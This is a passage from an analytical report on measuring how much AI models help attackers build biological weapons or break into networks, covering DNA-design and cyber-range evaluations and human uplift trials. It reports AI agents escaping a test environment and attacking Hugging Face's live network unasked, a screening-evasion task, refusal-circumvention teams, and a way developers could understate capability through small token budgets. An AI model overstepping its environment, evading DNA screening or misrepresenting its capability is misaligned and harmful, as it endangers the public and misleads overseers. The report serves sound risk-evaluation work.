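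Aum Shinrikyo supports the sceptics' case less than they often assume. The sect tried to make biological weapons and failed. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim says that the sect had not worked out where or how to release the agent, and that a better release could have killed hundreds or even thousands. The attack did fall short at a late step, as the sceptics would expect, but at least partly because of poor planning, and chatbots are good at planning.

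Some researchers also suspect that the sect's biological work failed partly because its lead scientist, a trained virologist, lacked textbook knowledge of the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, uses a simple calculation to show why an unskilled attacker would probably fail. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step:

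$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a chain has seven steps with a 50% chance of success each, the chance of completing it is $0.5^7$, or about 0.8%. If AI makes one step certain and doesn't help with the other six, that chance doubles, but only to 1.6%. Olvera thinks AI helps in roughly this way, because it helps substantially with obtaining materials but the other difficult steps are physical.

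Now suppose AI helps a little with every step, raising the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing the chain becomes $0.6^7$, or about 2.8%. A single attacker would still almost certainly fail, but success would be 3.6 times as likely. Across ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from 7.5% to about 25%.

The same chain therefore supports both sides, since sceptics can point to the low chance of success and people who worry about AI can point to the ratio. Their real disagreement is about whether AI helps with most of the steps or only a few. The hardest step also limits the overall chance of success. If AI made six steps certain but left the seventh at 5%, the chance of finishing would still be only 5%.

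The calculation assumes that an attacker gets one try at each step. But people who fail at a laboratory task often try again. If someone can make $r$ independent attempts at a step, the chance of success is $1-(1-p)^r$. The table shows how retries change the chance of completing the seven-step chain.

| Attempts allowed at each step | Chain completed, 50% per attempt | Chain completed, 60% per attempt | Ratio |
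|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 13.3% | 29.5% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 39.3% | 62.9% | 1.6 |

Retries make success far more likely with or without AI. They also shrink the ratio between the two success rates, so a study that gives people plenty of time to retry could find a smaller relative uplift even though more people succeed in both groups.

But retries use up materials and time, and a secret project is more likely to be discovered the longer it runs. Some steps may allow only one attempt. People also have to realise that a step has failed, and Olvera points out that someone who skips a check may discover the problem only three steps later. Good troubleshooting advice could make failures easier to spot and improve the next attempt.

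The steps are unlikely to be independent either. A careful person with good manual skills will tend to do well at all of them. Suppose half of a group have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is still 50%, but about 24% of the group, almost all from the skilled half, would complete all seven steps. That is 30 times the figure for independent steps.

Steps can also interfere with one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that materials, equipment and methods that work separately may not work together, and that contamination at one stage can ruin everything that follows. When this happens, multiplying the success rates measured separately for each step overestimates the chance of completing the whole process.

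Multiplying success rates across tasks does help explain one result from the 2025 laboratory trial. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that success on individual tasks was closer to 50%, but only about 6% of participants completed all three core tasks.

### Whether skill can be put into words

Brent and McKelvey argue that researchers should stop presuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. In their view, what people call tacit knowledge breaks down into separate capabilities, which they call "elements of success", including acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures. They argue that a model may be able to give guidance in words on each.

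Their main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011 with no formal scientific training, relying heavily on information from the internet. His notes describe choosing between alternatives and repeatedly solving unexpected problems, which is much more than following a recipe. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey consider his chemical work more complex than the laboratory manipulations involved in work with animal viruses.

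Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills without a teacher. It doesn't show how often this happens, because amateurs who tried and failed are less likely to become known. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to biology, where the materials are alive and sensitive to handling. Breivik succeeded without a chatbot, so his case is better evidence for a low skill barrier than for the claim that AI lowers it.

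Brent and McKelvey's other evidence comes from conversations with three models released in 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Britain's AI Security Institute later found that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Both findings strengthen the case that models can put much of the necessary know-how into words, but neither shows whether a novice could act on it, which is the point in dispute.

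Seth Donoughe, until recently the director of SecureBio's AI group, makes a more cautious case in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. He says his group has found that scientists overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how difficult it is to put their knowledge into a readable form. He infers that experts' tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, though he says it is still an open empirical question how much knowledge is irreducibly tacit. The post gives no data. His claim is also mainly about whether AI could do scientists' thinking for them, which it might do without giving a novice a scientist's manual skills.

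Revill and Jefferson (2023) take a position between the two sides, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Online video, for example, lets viewers watch a technique that would be hard to follow from a written description.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that chatbots can't make up for a novice's lack of knowledge and practical experience. AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors, and novices who lack basic knowledge of a field can't tell good advice from bad. Even perfect instructions would not give them laboratory skills or the experience to adapt a method to local conditions. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to test it in the laboratory.

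Her point about errors will weaken if models become more reliable, but her point about skill will not, unless chatbots can also watch people work and correct them. The two points can also conflict. If wrong advice stops novices, a more accurate chatbot could help them a great deal even if their manual skills don't improve.

### Equipment and materials

Besides skill, the second premise covers the laboratory and supplies an attacker needs, which a chatbot can't provide. Secrecy makes both harder to get and keep. Olvera notes that all laboratory equipment breaks or drifts out of adjustment, and that a group working in secret can't call a repair technician without risking exposure.

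Li and colleagues answered this objection when they introduced their test of hazardous knowledge. They doubt that equipment and materials will stay as hard to obtain as they are now, because laboratory automation is improving, outsourcing is growing and amateur laboratories are spreading. They add that some knowledge helps people get around controls on materials. Finally, they argue that knowledge of more dangerous threats increases the expected damage even if the other barriers remain.

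The point about controls is the most important because it undermines the division between text and materials. If a model can help someone obtain supplies, its knowledge affects two parts of the chain. The point about automation is mostly a forecast, but it applies to skill as well as equipment. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* also predicts that robots and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs.

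### People who already have the skills

The argument applies best to novices, because a working biologist may already have much of what text can't supply. Brent and McKelvey criticise existing tests for overlooking how AI could help people who are already skilled. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argues that the real danger lies with actors of middling ability, according to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a summary of his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

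A focus on novices could be misleading, because a small uplift for experts may matter more than a very large one for novices. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance at each step of a hypothetical seven-step chain from 10% to 20%. The chance of completing the chain rises 128-fold, but only from one in ten million to about one in 78,000. If AI instead raises an expert's chance at each step from 90% to 95%, the chance of completing the chain rises from 48% to 70%. That is only about a 1.5-fold increase, but it adds 22 successes per hundred attempts.

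Sceptics reasonably reply that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that no single expert has all the knowledge a weapon requires, since production, testing and release need different skills.

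The rarity of attacks can also be a reason to worry. If many people have the skills but almost none of them want to attack, the main protection is that skill and malice rarely occur in the same person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give malicious people of average ability the expertise they lack. The long record of peaceful biologists would then be little reassurance, because those biologists had to train for years first. How much AI weakens this protection depends again on whether it can make up for a lack of practical skill.

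### How later evidence could test the argument

If hands-on skill is the main barrier, AI should help novices more with planning on a screen than with work at the bench. At the bench, it should help them more with individual tasks than with a whole workflow. People with laboratory experience should get more out of the same advice, because they can carry it out and recognise when it is wrong. The University of Cambridge similarly says that AI's usefulness will depend on the stage of the work and on what the people involved can already do.

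If this argument is right, better written answers should also make little difference to novices' results at the bench, while practice with a mentor should make a large one. If a newer chatbot lets untrained people complete a workflow that earlier participants could not, with the same equipment and no extra training, then much of what those participants lacked was knowledge that a model could put into words. Robots that carry out the delicate work would get around the skill barrier, but that would not show that the barrier had never existed.

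A trial in which AI makes no difference is harder to interpret. The skill barrier would explain the 2025 result, but so would bad advice from the chatbots. SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave bad advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The best test of the argument is therefore how novices did when a model gave them correct and complete advice. If they usually failed even then, the obstacle was probably their lack of manual skill or their circumstances, but if they usually succeeded, it was probably the quality of the advice.

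## Tests in which an AI agent carries out the task

In an agent task, the model does the work itself, so the result doesn't depend on whether a novice understands its advice and has the manual skill to follow it. Agent tasks therefore test what a model can do more directly than written questions do, but they only suit jobs that a computer can carry out.

### How an agent task works

For each task, researchers choose a goal, a set of tools, an environment and a scoring rule. For the tax return described earlier, the goal is a correct return, the tools are a web browser and a calculator, and the environment is a folder of receipts and a copy of the tax office's website. The model writes a command, software called a scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes its next command. This cycle repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget, which researchers usually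 set in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

Researchers can score the outcome alone or count the steps the model completed. An outcome score for the tax return depends only on whether the tax office would accept the return. A step score gives credit for finding every receipt and adding them up correctly, even if the model then fills in the wrong form. Step scores show progress before any model can finish the whole job, but they can overstate a model's ability, because the tax office may reject a return with nine correct entries and one wrong one.

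A model may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so researchers repeat each task and report either the average success rate or how often the model succeeded at least once in several tries. For example, a model that succeeds on half its tries has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three. The average matters more if a failure would ruin the attempt or alert someone, but if an attacker can keep trying, the chance of at least one success is more relevant.

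Many of the tests below used ten runs, so the success rates they measured are very uncertain. If a model succeeds in 3 runs out of 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%.

### Designing DNA and programming a robot

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested models on a set of agent tasks that SecureBio built. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks and reports results for eight models.

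The tasks cover some of the steps someone might take to obtain a hazardous DNA sequence. Companies make DNA to order, but only up to a certain length, and they screen orders for dangerous sequences. In Fragment Design, the model has to divide a sequence into pieces that a company could make and that would rejoin correctly. In Screening Evasion, it has to disguise the pieces so that screening would miss them. In Liquid Handling Robot, it has to write a program that makes an inexpensive laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

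The models could run programs in all three tasks and search the web in two of them. For the robot, they could also try their program in a simulator. Each model attempted each task ten times, and software graded the submissions against fixed criteria, giving partial credit. For comparison, SecureBio paid biologists $200 to attempt each task without AI in at most five hours. The biologists had PhDs or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology, and at least two years of programming.

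| Task | Experts' average | Lowest and highest model averages | Models that refused at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 33% (12 experts) | 70% and 100% | 3 of 8 |
| Screening Evasion | 22% (13 experts) | 39% and 78% | 4 of 8 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 20% (9 experts) | 51% and 100% | none |

Liu and colleagues report that all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks. For Screening Evasion, this claim is based on only four models, because the scores exclude refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4 refused about 90% of the time, even though SecureBio had worded the instructions to hide their purpose.

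The models did best where good instructions already exist. Scientists have published a lot about designing DNA pieces and programming this robot, but nobody has published a method for the disguising task. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can apply established methods at an expert's level but are weaker at solving new problems.

The comparison put the experts at some disadvantage. Every task was a programming exercise, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA pieces by hand or with a purpose-built program, and some of the experts' mistakes were programming mistakes. SecureBio had also revised the models' instructions several times to get their best performance. On the other hand, the experts' instructions contained more hints about method, and SecureBio corrected their simplest coding mistakes before scoring. The results are good evidence that agents can do this work, but weaker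 evidence of how far they outperform biologists.

Fragment Design can no longer distinguish between the best models. By November 2026, 11 models had solved all ten of its target sequences at least once, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The report also warns that passing the software checks doesn't show that a company would accept the order or that the pieces would join in a laboratory.

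SecureBio checked the robot task in a laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high. In three experiments, a robot running the model's programs produced DNA with the expected sequence. The robot moved the liquids and carried out the joining reaction. A human assistant gave the model the kit maker's instructions, photographed the robot's work surface, told the model what each well contained, and loaded its programs. If a program wouldn't run, the assistant copied the error message to the model, which consistently fixed the fault on the next try. Researchers then put the DNA into bacteria, and a commercial company sequenced it.

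The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect the reason is that the human assistant kept sending error messages back to the model until the program ran, while in simulation the model didn't always check its own work. This required no biological insight, so even a person who contributes very little may improve an agent's results. But the experiment was easy, because it used a commercial kit and a piece of DNA that the manufacturer supplies to show that the kit works.

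### How quickly a failure can disappear

*Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), by Brady, Lee and colleagues at RAND, studied another way of obtaining DNA. A benchtop synthesiser makes short strands of DNA in the user's own laboratory, so the user doesn't have to send the sequence to a company. The researchers gave agents based on eight models a simulated control panel for one of these machines. The agents had to design strands for two targets: a gene for a harmless protein that glows green, and one segment of an influenza virus.

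Models released before GPT-5, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, consistently overlooked one requirement for the strands to join. The mistake would have ruined the experiment, but a user who spotted it could have fixed it with a few lines of code, so these models were closer to success than their scores suggested. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, including a review by experts, so any reassurance from the older models' failures would have lasted only months.

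The team also tested one agent's design for the glowing protein. Researchers made the DNA, assembled it and put it into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light. The agent's written laboratory instructions needed only minor changes. That agent used o3, one of the models that kept overlooking the requirement, so this one success doesn't show that its designs were reliable.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request involving influenza, so they succeeded only with the harmless gene. Brady and colleagues made no serious attempt to get around the refusals, and they warn against treating the refusals as effective protection. The study also didn't test what a person and an agent could achieve together. A follow-up for RAND, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), found that agents could manage the first steps of using specialised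 biological software. Lee, Worland and colleagues think agents might let people with less expertise use such tools, and they recommend testing what agents can design with the tools.

### Learning from experiments

None of these tasks required a model to improve a method using experimental results. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test of this that the company ran with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. They asked GPT-5 to improve a standard procedure for joining a harmless gene to a ring of DNA and getting bacteria to take it up.

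In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations of the joining step. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies that grew, and uploaded the data for the next round. They tested 44 variations of the joining step over five rounds and 13 variations of the uptake step in a single round. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA.

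A simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria produced most of the gain, improving results 36-fold on its own. A more inventive change to the joining step improved results 2.6-fold by adding two proteins that OpenAI believes nobody had used together in this way. Many of the other promising variations had smaller effects when the scientists repeated them.

The scientists did all the physical work in these experiments, so the results bear more on what AI could do for a skilled team than for a novice. The 79-fold gain also does not measure uplift, because OpenAI compared the new procedure with the standard one and not with what scientists might have come up with on their own in the same number of rounds.

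Red Queen Bio and a partner, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that could carry out the procedure from written instructions. On one of GPT-5's early variations, the improvement was 2.1-fold when the robot ran the experiment and 2.4-fold when human researchers did. But the robot's experiments produced only about a tenth as many colonies as the researchers' did. OpenAI lists the nuances of handling cells by hand among the areas where the robot needs to improve. Sceptics expect this kind of skill to be hard to put into words.

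Another project reduced the human role further by connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best recent work. This arrangement is still unusual, and *BioFirewall* (2026) describes the links between design software and automated laboratories as typically mock or dry runs. Someone who wanted to misuse a commercial robotic laboratory would also have to get the company that runs it to accept the work.

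SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* concludes that AI is widening access to some of the technical steps but can't yet automate the whole pathway. All the physical experiments described here used harmless DNA and short procedures. None required growing a virus or keeping a difficult experiment going for weeks.

Liu and colleagues want a test for every step of a pathway, so that researchers could combine the results into an estimate for the whole pathway. This estimate could be too high if work that passes the test at one step causes problems at the next. It could also be too low, because a person who corrected an agent's small mistakes might get much further than the agent alone.

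### From hacking puzzles to whole networks

In cyber security, testers can build the entire target out of software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models' cyber skills in 2023 by asking the models questions in chat. It then moved to puzzles and later to simulated attacks on whole networks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system that has a weakness, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to read the text. Scoring is simple because the model either obtains the flag or doesn't. Before April 2025, no model could solve AISI's expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

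AISI also estimates how long each task in one of its puzzle collections would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

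The puzzles are now too easy to measure how capable the best models are. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt, though AISI estimates that each would take an expert more than eight hours. This saturation is much clearer than the exact doubling times, which are uncertain because only some of the puzzles have been timed and experts estimated the rest.

A puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion can require dozens of steps across many computers. To test the whole sequence, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

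Both ranges contain a planted series of weaknesses. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no such series. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

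| Range | Model | Runs in which the model finished the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
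| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. AISI's initial figure for GPT-5.5 was 2 runs out of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and its later report gives 3. Even the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. If two equally able models each made ten runs and succeeded nine times in total, the split would be at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. The results on Zero Energy are much less uncertain. A model that succeeds in all 12 runs probably has a true success rate of at least 74% under those conditions.

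The average number of steps completed measures partial progress, which a count of finished attacks leaves out. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but it completed an average of 16 steps, which is halfway through. The April version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22.

In a 32-step task, a slightly more reliable model can finish far more often. If every step were equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish the task about 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish about 60% of the time. The completion rate can therefore rise suddenly even when the underlying skill improves gradually.

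On Zero Energy, the models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Models had not behaved this way on any of AISI's earlier ranges. In the biology tests, by contrast, older models did worst on the task that had no published method.

### Why a simulated attack is close to a real one

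An agent attacking a cyber range uses the same kinds of commands as it would against a real network. If the range is realistic, the agent has already carried out the steps of an attack, and someone could repeat them elsewhere by changing the target. A biology agent produces a design or a program, but somebody still has to obtain the materials, prepare the equipment and run the experiment.

Attacks on a computer are also cheap to repeat, and a failed run uses up no rare materials. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

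That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures. In a real company, the first failed attempt may set off an alarm, and the security team may then block the agent or fix the weakness it was trying to exploit. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time could be a serious threat to an unmonitored network but a much smaller one to a network with a competent security team. Results from a range without defenders may therefore greatly overstate the threat to a well-defended network.

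### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and the agent began with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained that access.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to Zero Energy, because it includes separate zones and automated protection on its computers. But it has no human or AI security team. AISI turned off one set of Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates. The network is small, has no real users and doesn't use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

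A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. The range was meant to test whether they could break in from outside, but the results show only what they could do after gaining a foothold. AISI plans to correct this and to test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. Many organisations have old systems and no round-the-clock monitoring, so the lack of defenders in the test would make less difference there.

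Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but didn't successfully attack any fully hardened target. Astra scored 52% on Irregular's measure of evasion, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If the two organisations' tests are comparable, the model improved greatly at attacking, going from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it, but hardly improved at avoiding detection.

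### How budgets and safeguards change a score

An agent's score depends heavily on how many tokens its testers let it use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its timed puzzles, so that it can compare results over time, but allows up to 100 million on its ranges. GPT-5.5 reliably solved only five of the six longest puzzles under the lower limit, but solved the sixth on every attempt without it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the models' chances of a successful attack rise with the number of tokens they use. A developer could therefore make a model look less capable without falsifying any results, by setting a small token budget.

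Better scaffolds and human guidance can also improve results, so an agent's failure is less reassuring. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a lower bound on capability. But successes can also depend on help, such as the extra access in Zero Energy.

AISI also tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Safeguards offer less protection on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the most advanced models, and AISI has since measured smaller gaps. It cautions that open-weight models may not match the more recent jumps in capability as quickly.

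### A trial with human attackers

A test of an agent working alone doesn't measure how much a model helps a person. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a trial in which Meta tried to measure this for Llama 3 405B. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and the model. Meta recorded how quickly they surveyed the network, found a possible weakness, exploited it and gained greater control.

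*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports no significant uplift in either group. But everyone used the model second, so practice, tiredness or a difference in difficulty between the challenges could have hidden an effect or created one. Meta could have separated these explanations by having a random half of the volunteers start with the model. An hour may also have been too short, and 23 of the 85 people scheduled to take part didn't complete both sessions.

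The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Meta found that Llama 3 was no better than conventional tools at capture-the-flag challenges, so it had little to offer an expert. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. But if an agent can complete an attack alone, a person who could never have managed it needs only to obtain the model and run it. That person's uplift would be infinite under the formula that Vaccaro and colleagues propose.

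### Intrusions into real networks

Real incidents can show whether these abilities work outside a simulation, and Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists several. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attacks have also targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

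The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest evidence that success in a simulation can transfer to real systems. OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test found previously unknown weaknesses and used them to attack a real company. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so a threat model that begins with a malicious person would not have covered the incident.

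Incidents are poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because outsiders seldom hear about the ones that fail. Testers using a range can calculate a success rate because they count the failures. The label "AI-assisted" is vague, since it could describe an agent that ran a whole operation or a chatbot that drafted one email. To judge how much each attack depended on AI, investigators would need records of what the agents did and what people did for them. Booz Allen Hamilton sells cyber security services, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the threat as urgent.

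## Human uplift trials done on screen

Agent tasks have no human participants, but most threat models in biology include a person who asks a model for advice and then acts on it. On-screen trials measure what people can produce at a computer with that advice. Meta's hacking trial was an early example. In the biology trials, volunteers write a plan or a laboratory procedure, or answer difficult questions.

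### How a trial works

Both groups get the same tasks and time limit, but the control group has only the internet, not the model. Graders then score the work using expert judgment or an answer key, ideally without knowing who had the model.

Most trials assign each volunteer to one group at random. This prevents researchers from favouring one group, but one group may still contain more able people by chance, especially if the groups are small. Researchers can instead have each volunteer alternate between tasks with AI and tasks without it. They can then compare each person's results with and without AI, so they need fewer people. But volunteers may learn something from a model on one task and use it on the next, when they are supposed to have only the internet. That would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

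### Ratios and differences

The size of an uplift depends a great deal on how researchers express it. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic (2026) describes a trial in which volunteers wrote a laboratory procedure for a difficult but already published virus. The volunteers had PhDs in biology. Those with AI earned an average of 0.64 of the available marks, and those with only the internet earned 0.37. The gain is a ratio of 1.73 or a difference of 0.27:

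$$\frac{0.64}{0.37} \approx 1.73 \qquad\qquad 0.64 - 0.37 = 0.27$$

A headline could therefore say that AI raised scores by 73% or by 27 percentage points, and both would be correct.

The ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. If marks can't exceed 1, the highest possible ratio in this trial was 1 divided by 0.37, or 2.7. If the control group had scored 0.10, the same 27-point gain would have given a ratio of 3.7. A higher ratio therefore doesn't always mean a more helpful model. Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a ratio of 1.97, but volunteers using Mythos Preview made fewer serious mistakes.

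Some studies report an odds ratio, which is larger still. The odds are the share of marks earned divided by the share missed. They were 1.78 (0.64/0.36) with AI and 0.59 (0.37/0.63) without it, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.

These figures don't measure the probability of success, because a procedure that earns 64% of the marks could still lack a step that everything else depends on. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card, the trial produced no complete procedures, so AI made no difference to the number of complete procedures.

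### Two trials of 2023 models

RAND and OpenAI published trials in early 2024. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but the trials show how easily a small sample or a model's refusals can obscure an effect.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model referred to as LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B.

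Four biology experts and four security experts scored the biological and operational feasibility of each plan from 1 to 9. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. This penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. Scores of 9 and 1 have a geometric mean of 3, compared with an ordinary average of 5.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But 12 teams are too few to show that the models didn't help. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the difference, so the models could have improved the plans by almost a point on average.

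Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to a model. RAND added three teams with different backgrounds, all of which had a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. However, the chat logs showed that this skill hadn't helped. The team did well on biology mainly because it had read the scientific literature carefully.

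OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Participants worked alone and had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks concerned different biological agents, so nobody could combine the answers into a complete plan.

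Graders who didn't know which volunteers had GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness, a measure of how much necessary detail an answer included, by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. The gain in completeness is harder to interpret because models write at length, while people searching the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

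OpenAI concluded that none of these gains was statistically significant. It had compared the groups on several measures and tasks, and each additional comparison raises the odds of finding a difference by chance. If ten independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. OpenAI therefore set a stricter standard for each comparison. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure.

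The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI's statistical methods underestimated the effect, according to *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The stricter standard also makes a study more likely to miss a real danger, so the result is better described as weak evidence of a small gain than as evidence of no gain.

Refusals affected the two trials differently. RAND's LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B answered more readily, but one team said it sometimes took four or five attempts, and teams lost time checking its answers. OpenAI gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. A text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'.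 The experts' larger gain could therefore have come from their training, the model that refused less, or both.

Both organisations may have overstated their conclusions, as Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND announced with its report that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although the trial had tested only planning. Brent and McKelvey later argued the opposite in a RAND publication, but their work had no control group.

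### Anthropic's trials

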